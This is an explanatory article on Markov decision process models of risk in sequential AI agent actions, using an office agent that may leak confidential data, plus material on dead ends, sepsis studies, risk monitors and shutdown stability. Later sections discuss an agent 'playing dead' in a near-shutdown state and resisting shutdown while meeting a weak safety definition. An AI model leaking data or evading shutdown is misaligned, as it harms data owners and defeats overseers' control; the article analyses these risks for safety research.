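# Markov decision process models of risk in sequential AI decisions: unsafe states, accumulating probability and changing dynamics

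## What a Markov decision process is and how it represents risk

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent making a series of decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. Operations researchers developed it in the 1950s. It is now also used in economics, ecology and healthcare, and it is the standard framework of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns how to act from rewards.

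Markov decision processes (MDPs) suit the study of risk because some dangers come from a sequence of decisions rather than any single one. For example, an AI agent with access to files and email might read a confidential file, write a summary, and email the summary to somebody outside the company. A reviewer who checked each action separately would probably approve all three, but together they leak data. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) call this pattern "safety drift" in *SAFETYDRIFT*. The danger of the email depends on what the agent read beforehand, which the modeller can include in the MDP's state.

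### States, actions and policies

At each step, the agent observes the current state, takes an action and moves to the next state. *Specification* (Van Roy, 2025), the first in a series of Stanford lecture notes, builds the model from a set of states, a set of actions and the transition probabilities. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the next state is s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. For any s and a, the probabilities of all possible next states add up to 1.

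Van Roy's simplest example is a queue at a service station. The state is the number of people waiting, the actions are fast and slow service, and new customers arrive at random. A conversation can be modelled the same way. The chatbot's message is the action, and the other party's unpredictable reply moves the conversation to its next state. The modeller decides what counts as a step, such as one call to a software tool, one message or one day's work. Readers can't interpret a risk figure "per step" without knowing which was chosen.

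A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. In general, it assigns a probability to each action given everything that has happened so far. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, not on the earlier history or the time. It can still be random, but if it always picks the same action in the same state, it is deterministic. For the queue, "use fast service when more than ten people are waiting" is a deterministic stationary policy.

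Rewards are numbers attached to states and actions, with penalties as negative rewards. They are usually added up as the discounted return, R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Since the return depends on chance, the standard objective is its expected value, the average over all possible runs. Rewards are needed to decide which policy is best, but calculating how dangerous a given policy is requires only the policy, the transition probabilities, a starting state and a horizon, which is the number of steps over which the risk is counted.

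### The Markov property

A sequence of random states X₀, X₁, X₂, … has the Markov property if, for every time t and every set Y of possible states,

P(Xₜ₊₁ ∈ Y | X₀, …, Xₜ) = P(Xₜ₊₁ ∈ Y | Xₜ).

Once the present state is known, earlier states do not help predict the next one. In an MDP, this Markov property also takes the action into account. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2011) states that the probabilities of the next state and of the reward depend only on the current state and action.

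In practice, whether the Markov property holds depends mostly on how the modeller defines the states. If the office agent's state records only which program is open, the property fails, because whether the action "send" leaks data depends on which file the agent opened ten steps earlier. Adding whether the agent is holding confidential material to the state fixes this particular failure.

The same repair works whenever the next state depends on the last k states. *Introduction to Markov Chains* (Border, 2020) explains that one can define a larger state that lists all k of them, and the Markov property holds again. The number of states grows quickly, since ten basic states and a memory of three steps already make a thousand combined states. The state could even be the entire history, though Border remarks that this "defeats the point", since a Markov process should have a simple structure.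 A language model's input may well be the whole conversation so far. If the state is that full text, the Markov property holds trivially, but hardly any state occurs twice, and nobody can estimate the probability of leaving a state from a single observation. A usable model needs a coarse description that still includes the parts of the past that matter for the danger in question.

### From decision process to Markov chain

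Once the agent follows a fixed stationary policy, the actions drop out of the description. The probability of moving from s to s′ is the average over the actions, weighted by how often the policy π chooses each:

P_π(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a).

Once the rule for choosing actions is fixed, a Markov decision process becomes a Markov chain, a set of states with the probabilities of moving between them. Most calculations of accumulated risk use this chain.

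If the policy is not stationary, the states may not form a Markov chain. Van Roy (2025), in *Dynamics*, gives the counterexample of a traveller on a network who picks the next stop at random but never goes straight back to the previous one. Although the network satisfies the Markov property for every state and action, the traveller's sequence of stops does not, because anyone who knows the previous stop can rule out one candidate for the next. Similarly, if an AI agent keeps private notes from earlier tasks that influence its actions, and the modelled state leaves them out, the states alone need not form a Markov chain, however well the modeller has described the environment.

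### An agent with three states

In a small example with illustrative numbers, the office agent is always in one of three states. In Normal, it is working with ordinary material. In Strained, it has confidential text in its working files. In Unsafe, confidential text has left the company.

In Normal the agent acts riskily 3% of the time, by opening confidential material that the task doesn't require, and this moves it to Strained. In Strained it acts riskily 20% of the time, by sending something outside. Half of those messages contain confidential text and lead to Unsafe; after the other half the agent is still in Strained. The remaining 80% of its actions in Strained are cautious, and one in four of these clears the confidential text away and returns the agent to Normal. As an MDP with its policy, the example looks like this:

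| State | Action | Share of choices | To Normal | To Strained | To Unsafe |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal | cautious | 97% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Normal | risky | 3% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Strained | cautious | 80% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Strained | risky | 20% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Averaging over the actions gives the Markov chain. The probability of going from Strained to Normal, for instance, is 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20.

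| From | To Normal | To Strained | To Unsafe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Strained | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row adds up to 1. The agent can't go from Normal to Unsafe in one step, and the rise from 3% to 20% means that a risky action leads to a state where further risky actions are more likely. The example has no "task finished" state. The agent goes from one task to the next, so the horizon alone determines how long its exposure lasts.

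### Absorbing states, hazard and survival

Unsafe is an absorbing state, which means the process never leaves it. The table shows this as a probability of 1 of remaining in Unsafe. Absorbing states need not be bad. The standard example in LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains* is a drunkard who wanders between street corners until he reaches either his home or a bar, and stays there. Some failures are not absorbing. For example, Van Roy treats a queue of more than 20 people as a failure, and such a queue can shrink again.

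A chain is absorbing if it has at least one absorbing state and can reach one from every state, perhaps in several steps. Its other states are transient. Normal and Strained are transient, even though the agent may move between them many times. Over unlimited time, an absorbing chain ends in an absorbing state with probability 1. Unsafe is the only absorbing state in the example, so an agent that ran forever would certainly reach it. It is therefore more useful to calculate the probability of reaching Unsafe within a given horizon.

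To follow the danger step by step, it helps to borrow two quantities from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event such as death or breakdown. Let T be the step at which the agent first enters Unsafe. The hazard at step t is the probability of entering at that step, given that the agent has not entered before:

h(t) = P(T = t | T > t − 1).

The survival probability S(t) is the chance of still not having entered by step t. Surviving t steps means surviving each of them in turn, so

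S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

The reach probability, the chance of entering Unsafe within H steps, is then 1 − S(H). Suresh, Severn and Ghosh (2022) note in *Survival prediction models*, a tutorial for medical statisticians, that the hazard in discrete time is a conditional probability, so it lies between 0 and 1, while in continuous time it is a rate.

The hazard at each step is conditional on the agent not having failed earlier. If the hazard is 10% at every step, the chance that an agent fails at exactly the second step, as calculated from the start, is 9%, because one run in ten has already ended. Someone who divided the number of failures at each step by the initial number of runs would see the figures fall and might conclude that the agent was becoming safer, even though the hazard was constant.

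In the three-state example, the chance of failing at the next step is 0 in Normal and 0.10 in Strained. For an observer who knows only that the agent began in Normal and has not yet failed, the hazard is the average of these two numbers, weighted by the probability that the agent is now in each state. The hazard is zero at the first step and positive at the second because the agent may by then have moved to Strained, even though the probabilities in the table have not changed.

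### Three meanings of "stationary"

In the literature, "stationary" can describe the environment, the agent or the long-run behaviour of the chain. These are separate properties, and confusing them can lead to bad risk estimates.

Dynamics are stationary when the environment's transition probabilities are the same at every time step, so the same action in the same state has the same chance of leading to each next state today as it will next month. This assumption fails if the company changes its email filter in March. The Markov property itself allows transition probabilities to change over time. Border notes that some authors nevertheless include constancy over time in the definition of a Markov chain, while others leave it out and then assume it almost immediately. A reader who sees the term "Markov chain" should therefore check which convention applies.

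A stationary policy is a property of the agent. An agent that double-checks every outgoing email only during its first week does not have a stationary policy, even if it looks only at the current state at any given moment. The second table stays constant if the dynamics and the policy are both stationary, and a change in either can alter it. For example, the 0.03 in the top row may change when a developer replaces the language model inside an agent, even though the office and its email system stay the same.

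A stationary distribution is a set of probabilities over the states that stays the same after one more step. If μ is the row of these probabilities and P is the table of transition probabilities, then μP = μ. Van Roy calls it a steady state distribution, and others call it "invariant" or "equilibrium". Every chain with finitely many states has at least one stationary distribution, and some have many. For example, if a chain has two absorbing states, any division of the probability between them is stationary. A chain may also never settle into a stationary distribution. A chain that alternates between two states does so only if it starts with half the probability on each.

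In the three-state example, the only stationary distribution puts all the probability on Unsafe. This means that the agent eventually ends up in Unsafe, but it doesn't show when. If the agent starts in Normal, its probabilities of being in Normal, Strained and Unsafe change from step to step, even though the dynamics and policy are both stationary. We therefore can't conclude that the risk per step is constant because the system is "stationary", in any of the three senses of the word.

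### Why maximising expected reward does not limit the chance of disaster

Most reinforcement learning works with rewards, but an agent that earns as much reward as possible is not necessarily safe. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023) mapped 72 papers on safe reinforcement learning and found no general definition of risk in the field. The traditional criteria it lists, including the expected return, its variance and its worst case, are all functions of the reward.

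An expected value is an average over many possible runs, so a few excellent runs can outweigh many bad ones. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) illustrates this with a repeated coin toss in which the expected return grows by 5% per toss while the most likely return shrinks. This happens, for example, if heads adds 50% and tails takes away 40%. Starting from 100, the four equally likely results of two tosses are 225, 90, 90 and 36. The average is above 110, but three of the four results are losses, and the chance of being ahead approaches zero as the tosses continue.

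A designer can attach a large penalty to the unsafe state, but Geibel and Wysotzki object that the designer still doesn't know how probable the disaster is under the resulting policy. Suppose one policy earns 100 with a 1% chance of disaster and another earns 90 with a 0.1% chance. With a penalty of 1,000, the more dangerous policy still has the higher expected return, 90 against 89. The penalty needed depends on the problem. *ROSARL* (2023) derives a sufficient size from how much the choice of policy affects the chance of reaching a safe goal and from how long a run is expected to last. Discounting weakens the penalty, since with γ = 0.95 a penalty 100 steps away counts for about 0.6% of its nominal size. Geibel and Wysotzki also doubt that some losses belong in the reward at all. In their chemical plant example, the return is the plant's yield, and they find it inappropriate to put an explosion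 that kills people on the same scale.

Penalising variance doesn't solve the problem either, because an agent can fail very predictably. In Geibel and Wysotzki's experiments, a policy that headed for the error states as fast as possible had no higher variance than one that headed for the goal as fast as possible. They therefore define risk as the probability of entering an error state under a given policy, and keep it separate from the return. *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (2020) also defines risk as the probability of reaching a failure state, and notes that policies with a high expected payoff can have a high risk.

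## Deciding which states count as unsafe

If risk is the probability of entering an error state, someone has to decide which states are errors. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues suggest eleven questions to help, including which situations the agent should avoid at all costs, which it should avoid if possible, and whether it senses the world correctly. The answers determine which states are labeled as errors, whether the agent can leave a bad state, and how a run can end. Either of the last two can change the calculated risk a great deal.

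### Recoverable and irreversible harm

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues counted 178 "risk factors", meaning dangerous or undesirable features of an environment, in the literature on safe reinforcement learning. The two most common types were hazard states (36) and death states (32). A hazard state is one the agent should avoid but can continue from, and researchers commonly count how often the agent enters it. A death state, such as a hole in a grid world, ends the agent's attempt at the task.

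Modellers normally make a death state absorbing and calculate the probability of reaching it. *ProbGuard* (2025), which models agents' behaviour as Markov chains, treats a car collision this way, since a crashed car can't reach its destination. A hazard state can be an ordinary state with a cost per visit, and the natural measure is then the expected total cost.

Treating Unsafe as an absorbing state changes the result even if every other number stays the same. Suppose the office agent's employer always fully recalled a leaked message at the next step, which returned the agent to Normal. In the long run, the agent would spend about 9 steps in every 1,000 in Unsafe. If each recall cost $500, leaks would cost about $4.50 per step on average. If Unsafe were absorbing, the same agent would be certain to fail eventually.

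The literature mapping classifies 57 of the risk factors as reversible, 74 as irreversible and 47 as blocking, but "irreversible" only means that the agent can still reach its goal with some loss of reward. "Blocking" means that the agent can't reach its goal, which is closer to an absorbing failure. All three categories describe the agent's own task, and in 148 of the 178 cases the agent was also the main victim. An office agent that leaked customer records and then finished its assignment with full reward would fall under "reversible". When an agent handles other people's data or money, a better criterion is whether those people can recover.

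Whether a state counts as unsafe often depends on the deployment. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which classifies agent actions into five levels of reversibility, gives the example of an edited file. A saved copy may make the edit recoverable, but restoring it can erase a colleague's later work. The paper also keeps reversibility separate from severity, which seems right, since a typo in a sent email is permanent but trivial. *Task-State Governance* (2026) adds a middle category of "compensatable" actions. An agent that has sent a mistaken notification can send a cancellation, but the recipient may already have acted on the first message. The model should then account for the remaining damage.

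It is safer to model an unsafe state as absorbing unless somebody can name the recovery procedure and who carries it out. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remembering between tasks, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. Mechanisms for undoing outside effects, such as payments, were even rarer.

### Dead ends

Harm may become unavoidable some time before it occurs. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) labels an action in a given state as unsafe if it has any chance of leading to an unsafe state at the next step. In the office example, only the risky action in Strained is unsafe under this rule. The rule is strict about small probabilities. If every action carried a one-in-a-million chance of harm at the next step, every action would be labeled unsafe. But the rule covers only the next step, so scheduling a confidential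 email to go out in an hour counts as safe even if nobody can cancel it.

The state after scheduling is a dead end. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, define P\*(s) as the highest probability, under any policy, of reaching the goal from state s. A dead end is a state where P\*(s) = 0. Other researchers call a state a dead end only if failure is certain whatever the agent does. The two definitions agree if every run ends in success or failure, but a state from which the agent can only wander forever is a dead end under the first definition and not the second.

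Both definitions consider all possible policies. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) distinguishes dead ends under every policy from states that are dead ends only under one particular policy. If the office agent could cancel the scheduled email but never does, a better agent or an alert supervisor could still prevent the leak. In the Markov chain for the agent's current policy, this state looks the same as a true dead end, because failure is certain from both. The modeller therefore has to look for true dead ends in the MDP, before fixing the policy. Dhodapkar and Pishori's "point of no return" is a weaker condition, requiring only that the chance of a violation within five steps exceed 85%, so some runs can still escape.

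The best-known attempt to find dead ends in real data is *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021), which studied patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked for conditions from which a patient would die regardless of later treatment, using the hospital records of 19,611 intensive-care patients, of whom 1,881 died. Each step covered four hours, and the possible actions were 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and blood-pressure drugs.

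The method uses a reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else, without discounting. The best achievable expected return after treatment a in state s, written Q(s, a), is therefore minus the lowest possible probability of death. A value of −0.3 means that the patient has a 30% chance of dying even if doctors make the best choice at every later step. In a dead end, Q is −1 for every treatment. A second network estimates the chance of recovery, as a check. The theory also gives a rule that the probability of choosing a in state s should be no higher than 1 + Q(s, a). A treatment that leads to death or a dead end 80% of the time should make up at most 20% of choices, and the rule forbids only treatments that are certain to lead to one of these outcomes.

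The researchers tested the trained networks on 2,942 patients whose records they had held back from training. At 24 hours before death, the networks red-flagged more than 12% of the treatments doctors gave to patients who died, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. They also identified 2.7% of these patients as being in a dead end up to 48 hours before death, with a false positive rate of 0.2%. Patients' estimated prospects typically began to fall four to eight hours before the first flag.

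These flags are much weaker evidence than the definition of a dead end suggests, since death is certain under every treatment in a true dead end. A patient's condition got a red flag if, under the median treatment, the estimated chance of death was at least 25% and the estimated chance of recovery was at most 75%. Fatemi and colleagues warn against reading the flags as mathematical dead ends, and they did not test the method on data from another hospital. Past records also can't show what would have happened to a patient under a treatment no doctor tried.

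Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023) tried to give earlier warnings in a follow-up, *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, by using the average of the worst outcomes instead of the overall average. When they applied the new method to 6,188 patients, warnings came about 10 hours earlier on average. It also better separated patients who died from survivors, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.79 against 0.66, where 0.5 is no better than chance. They do not claim that the flagged treatments caused the deaths.

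When no policy can rule out a dead end, the modeller must also decide how bad it is. Kolobov and colleagues contrast missing a concert, which costs the price of the ticket, with dying on Mount Everest. A finite penalty works for the concert, but it can rank states wrongly. Suppose a dead end has a penalty of 1,000, and a state's only action costs 10.01 and leads to the goal 1% of the time and to a dead end otherwise. The expected cost from that state is 10.01 + 990 = 1,000.01, so it ranks below a dead end even though the agent could still reach the goal. They fix this by letting the agent give up in any state for a penalty of 1,000. For Everest, they would first maximise the probability of reaching the goal, then choose the lowest-cost policy among those that achieve that maximum.

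### What the state has to remember

A history variable is a part of the state that records something about the past. Dhodapkar and Pishori describe an agent by the most sensitive data it has read (five levels), the most powerful type of tool it has used (four levels) and whether its actions are reversible (three levels). A set of rules sorts the resulting 60 states into five levels of risk. Each of the first two variables is a running maximum, so updating it requires only its old value and the latest action.

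The third variable is supposed to cover all the agent's actions, but the update formula replaces it with the value for the latest action. If an agent permanently deleted a file and then read a public web page, its actions would again count as fully reversible, unless the deletion had already put the agent in the absorbing violation state.

A variable that can never fall has the opposite weakness, because it can't represent recovery. In the office example, clearing away the confidential text takes the agent from Strained back to Normal, but a state defined as "most sensitive data read so far" would stay at the higher level permanently. Whether the state should be able to fall depends on where the information is. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's context, which a developer can always roll back by truncating it, from changes to the outside world, which may be permanent.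 If the agent deletes the file but the text remains in its conversation history, it hasn't returned to Normal.

One way to check whether the state contains enough information is to add the previous state and see if predictions improve. When Dhodapkar and Pishori did this with their five risk levels, accuracy in predicting the next level rose from 75.3% to 81.6%, and to 83.6% with a third state. A statistical test also rejected the Markov property. Yet a monitor with the extra memory caught the same share of violations with the same rate of false alarms, so an incomplete state can still be good enough for a particular decision.

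Adding memory to the state can also make the model unmanageable. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, point out that an MDP can represent even an agent that keeps learning during deployment if the state includes the agent's changing parameters. But just ten parameters of 16 bits each have 2¹⁶⁰ possible settings. In an open-ended environment, it may be impossible to list what the state should contain.

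Sometimes the modeller knows what the state should contain but nobody can observe it. This problem appears only twice among the 178 risk factors in the literature mapping, perhaps because so many of the experiments are simple simulations. Suppose a supervisor can't tell Normal from Strained and sees only that the agent is "working". The chance of failure at the next step is 0 at the start, 0.3% after one step and 0.5% after two. This risk depends on how long the agent has been running, so "working" is not a Markov state.

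The standard solution is a partially observable MDP, in which the observer keeps a probability for each hidden state and updates it after every observation. These probabilities, called the belief state, can serve as the state of a new MDP. As Gunter and colleagues note, there are infinitely many possible beliefs, so the modeller has to round them to get a finite model. The researchers in the sepsis study instead used a neural network to summarise each patient's measurements up to that point and the last treatment.

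A belief state restores the Markov property, but it doesn't reveal which state an agent is actually in. After two steps, about 5% of the office agents that haven't failed are in the Strained state. A supervisor who couldn't tell which ones would have to stop about twenty agents to catch one Strained agent.

### Safe endings

So far, the office agent has had no way to finish its work safely, so it was bound to fail eventually. The same is true of any finite Markov chain with fixed probabilities in which Unsafe is absorbing and reachable from every other state. In such a chain, there is some number of steps m and some p > 0 such that the agent, wherever it starts, has at least probability p of failing within m steps. Its chance of surviving k such periods in a row is therefore at most (1 − p)ᵏ, which approaches zero as k grows.

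This argument does not depend on the agent's skill or intentions, and it applies equally to an agent with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per step. Dhodapkar and Pishori's conclusion that every unsupervised agent eventually commits a violation follows from a model with no safe ending.

Now let the agent finish its assignment from Normal with probability 0.01 per step and enter a second absorbing state, Done:

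| From | To Normal | To Strained | To Unsafe | To Done |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Strained | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Done | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Let u_N and u_S be the probabilities of ending in Unsafe from Normal and from Strained. Each is the average of the probabilities one step later:

u_N = 0.96 u_N + 0.03 u_S

u_S = 0.20 u_N + 0.70 u_S + 0.10

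The solution is u_N = 1/2 and u_S = 2/3. The chance that an agent starting in Normal eventually leaks data has fallen from 1 to 0.5, although the agent is no more careful in either state. If its chance of finishing were three times as high, at 0.03 per step, with the increase taken from the chance of staying in Normal, the figure would be 0.25. When a run can end in more than one way, the chance of a leak depends on how quickly the agent reaches each ending.

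An end state is safe only if the danger stops there. If the company gives the agent a new assignment whenever it finishes one, reaching Done starts another run. A risk figure calculated with Done as the end state therefore applies to only one assignment. Each assignment has a 50% chance of a leak, and the chance of at least one leak in ten assignments is 99.9%.

### Shutdown as a safe ending

Gunter and colleagues define the safe set as a group of absorbing shutdown states, in which the agent has switched itself off or handed control to humans. They ask whether an agent that reaches one of these states in testing will still do so in a slightly different environment, and they prove results for two kinds of agent.

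The first result is about agents that are nearly optimal for a known reward function. Suppose that in the original MDP, every policy within ε of the best possible return reaches the safe set in at most N steps on average. Then in any sufficiently similar MDP, every policy within ε/2 of the best return reaches it in at most N + 1 steps on average. Two MDPs are similar if each state in one has a close counterpart in the other, where the same actions earn similar rewards and lead with similar probabilities to states that are also close to each other.

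The theorem also requires the safe set to be isolated, meaning that no state outside it closely resembles a state inside it. Without this condition, the agent can "play dead". The counterexample adds a state that looks almost exactly like shutdown, but where the agent can choose an action that gives it a tiny chance of leaving at each step. This changes the MDP by an arbitrarily small amount, yet nearly optimal policies never reach real shutdown. The guarantee therefore depends on engineers being able to distinguish an agent that is off from one that is waiting.

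For the second result, the policy is fixed and the reward doesn't matter. A language model is the main example, with states based on its internal numerical representation of the text it receives. If a small change in the input can change the model's action probabilities only by a limited amount, then a small enough change in the environment can't make the probability of shutdown drop suddenly. The theorem limits the drop to the size of the change multiplied by

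(1 / (1 − λ)) × (1 + 1 / (1 − λ)) × (number of safe states),

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the table of transitions among the states from which the agent can still reach safety. It is close to 1 when runs last a long time.

This limit can be very loose. In the office example with Done as the only safe state, λ is about 0.981 and the multiplier is about 2,900. If the entries in the table change by 0.0001 in total, the formula allows the probability of reaching Done to fall by as much as 0.29. The most harmful change of that size, moving 0.00005 from "Normal to Done" to "Normal to Unsafe", lowers it by about 0.0025. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are weak and may cover only impractically small changes. They also expect the problem to grow with capability, because a more capable model is better at telling testing from deployment, so its representations of the two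 differ more.

Their definition of safety is also easy to satisfy. Adding a 1/N chance of shutdown to every transition brings any agent to the safe set within N steps on average, for the same reason that eventual failure is certain in a model without Done. An agent could resist shutdown for months, do serious damage and still meet the definition. A modeller can tighten the definition, for example by counting only shutdowns within five minutes of deployment, but the state then has to include a clock.

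## Calculating how the chance of reaching an unsafe state builds up

The simplest way to calculate risk is to assume the same hazard p at every step. The agent then avoids unsafe states for H steps with probability (1 − p)ᴴ. With a hazard of 0.001, the probability of lasting 1,000 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so about 63% of agents fail within 1,000 steps. Half fail by step 693.

Adding up the hazards would give 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, or certain failure. The sum is too high because it includes risk for agents that have already failed. Adding works well when the total is small, and for ten steps both methods give 1.0%. Solving the formula for the hazard shows that an operator who accepts a 1% chance of failure over 1,000 steps needs a hazard of about 0.00001 per step.

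### Hazards that fall over time

If the hazard changes from step to step, the probability of survival is the product of the factors 1 − h(t), and their order doesn't matter. *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, a blog post about human extinction, points out that a one-off danger lowers the probability of surviving to any later time by the same factor whenever it occurs, provided that it doesn't change later hazards.

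With a constant hazard above zero, the chance of surviving forever is zero. Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, concludes that for anything to last indefinitely, from a species to the data on a hard drive, its yearly chance of survival must rise towards 1. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. If every hazard is below 1, the chance of never failing is above zero exactly when the sum of the hazards is finite.

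Since 1 − h is never larger than e⁻ʰ, the chance of survival is at most e raised to minus the sum of the hazards, so it approaches zero if the sum is infinite. If the sum is finite, the hazards remaining after some step add up to less than one half. The agent then has a better than even chance of surviving those remaining steps and a positive chance of surviving the finite number of steps before them, so its overall chance of survival is positive.

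If the hazard at step t shrinks like 1/t, the chance of survival eventually falls to zero, but if it shrinks like 1/t², some chance of survival remains however long the agent runs. With hazards of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of surviving H steps is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × …, which cancels to 1/(H + 1). About 1% of agents survive 100 steps and about 0.1% survive 1,000. With hazards of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance is (H + 2)/(2H + 2), which is 50.5% after 100 steps and never falls below 50%.

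Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use the continuous-time version of this condition to study whether civilisation can avoid destroying itself. In one of their examples, the hazard at time t is (1 + t)ᵏ⁻², where k sets how fast dangerous technology advances while safety measures improve at a fixed pace. With k = 0.5, the total hazard over all time is 2, and civilisation survives forever with probability e⁻², or about 14%. With k = 1.5, the hazard still falls towards zero, but the total is infinite, so eventual catastrophe is certain.

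A small constant risk is enough to ruin an otherwise successful strategy. Eubanks imagines somebody who stores copies of some data on drives that each have a 50% chance of failing in any year. They add one copy every year and replace any drives that fail, so the data are lost only if all the drives fail in the same year. The yearly chance of losing the data is then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the data survive forever with probability 0.289. But if there is any fixed yearly chance of an event that destroys all the copies at once, the probability of surviving forever is zero.

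In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) applies the finite-sum condition to an AI system that repeatedly proposes changes to itself. A gate accepts or rejects each change, and its probabilities of accepting an unsafe one must have a finite sum. This condition guarantees only that the probability of staying safe is above zero. For example, the hazards 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … satisfy it, but half of the agents still fail. Scrivens therefore overstates the result at one point by calling the system "almost surely safe", which would mean safe with probability 1.

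Meeting the condition can also mean rejecting almost all good changes. Suppose the gate is a classifier whose scores for safe and unsafe changes follow two normal distributions with means one standard deviation apart. Scrivens calculates that if the gate's error probabilities may add up to no more than 1 over a million proposals, it could accept at most about 87 of a million good changes. Scrivens compares this with 500,000 for a gate that accepts a change only with a mathematical proof that it is safe.

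No test of finite length can show that the hazards have a finite sum, because the sum depends on what happens after the test.

### Working backwards from the horizon

In the office example, the hazard depends on whether the agent is in Normal or Strained, so we need a calculation that keeps track of both. Let u_N(k) and u_S(k) be the probabilities of entering Unsafe within the next k steps from Normal and from Strained. With no steps left, both are zero. With k + 1 steps left, the agent takes one step and then has k left, so

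u_N(k + 1) = 0.97 u_N(k) + 0.03 u_S(k)

u_S(k + 1) = 0.20 u_N(k) + 0.70 u_S(k) + 0.10

With one step left, the risk is 0 from Normal and 0.10 from Strained. With two steps left, it is 0.03 × 0.10 = 0.003 from Normal and 0.70 × 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.17 from Strained. Repeating the calculation gives the following:

| Steps left | Failure probability from Normal | Failure probability from Strained |
|---:|---:|---:|
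| 1 | 0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 17.0% |
| 5 | 2.2% | 28.2% |
| 10 | 6.3% | 34.9% |
| 50 | 35.6% | 55.7% |
| 100 | 59.8% | 72.3% |

This method is called backward recursion because it begins at the horizon and works back to the present. *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Abate, Prandini and colleagues, 2008) applies it to systems that combine discrete and continuous states. Its example is a building where only one room's heater can be on at a time and every room's temperature must stay within a set range. The recursion also works if the transition probabilities change over time, as long as the modeller knows them and uses the correct ones at each step.

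A ten-step task that starts in Normal has a 6.3% risk of reaching an unsafe state, so the certainty of eventual failure does not indicate how risky a short task is. The same is true of Dhodapkar and Pishori's model, since only 4 of their 90 runs on system administration tasks contained a violation. They therefore based their monitor on the risk within a fixed number of steps.

In Dhodapkar and Pishori's model, an agent at the "mild" level has a 46.3% chance of a violation within five steps, compared with 29.5% for an agent at "critical", even though critical is two levels higher. This is partly because an agent at the mild level has a 13% chance per step of jumping directly to a violation, while one at the critical level stays there 93% of the time. They also attribute the reversal to pooling different kinds of task, since it disappears when they model each kind separately.

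A robot with continuous positions and speeds has infinitely many states, so nobody can fill in the table exactly. *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023) compares two approximations. One divides the states into a finite number of cells and calculates upper and lower limits on the risk from each cell. Smaller cells bring these limits closer to the true value but require more computation.

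The other approximation uses a barrier function, which assigns every state a number B that is never negative and is at least 1 in unsafe states. If the expected value of B rises by at most β in any step from a safe state, the probability of failure within H steps is at most B(start) + βH. In the office example, we can set B to 0 in Normal, 0.303 in Strained and 1 in Unsafe. The expected rise is then at most 0.0091 per step, so the ten-step risk is at most 9.1%, reasonably close to the true 6.3%. If we instead set B to 0 in Strained, the expected rise can be 0.10 per step, and the ten-step limit is 100%, which is useless. Laurenti and Lahijanian found a similar gap for a randomly drifting point that had to stay between −1 and 1 for ten steps. A well-chosen barrier function guaranteed at least an 83% chance of safety, while one that was zero throughout the safe region gave no useful guarantee.

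### Expected visits and the mean time to failure

Backward recursion has to be repeated for every horizon. For the average behaviour over a whole run, there is a single formula. Let Q be the part of the transition table that covers only the states in which the agent has not yet failed:

| From | To Normal | To Strained |
|---|---:|---:|
| Normal | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Strained | 0.20 | 0.70 |

Multiplying Q by itself n times gives the probabilities that the agent is in each of these states after n steps. Adding up the probabilities of being in Strained at step 0, step 1, step 2 and so on gives the expected number of steps that the agent spends there. For all the states at once, this sum is

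I + Q + Q² + Q³ + … = (I − Q)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The formula is correct because multiplying the left side by (I − Q) cancels every term except I. Mathematicians call (I − Q)⁻¹ the fundamental matrix. In the example it contains these expected visits, and adding up each row gives the mean number of steps to failure:

| Start | Visits to Normal | Visits to Strained | Mean steps to failure |
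|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| Strained | 66.7 | 10 | 76.7 |

The starting state counts as a visit. The expected number of visits to Strained is ten from either start, because each visit has a one-in-ten chance of ending in failure and an agent that leaves for Normal always comes back eventually. If the chain has more than one ending, the probability of each ending is the expected number of visits multiplied by the chance of that ending per visit. This gives the 50% chance of a leak in the version with Done.

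The fundamental matrix is also useful for comparing safeguards. Halving the chance of going from Normal to Strained would raise the mean time to failure from 110 steps to 210. Halving the chance of going from Strained to Unsafe instead, with the agent staying in Strained more often, would raise it only to about 187.

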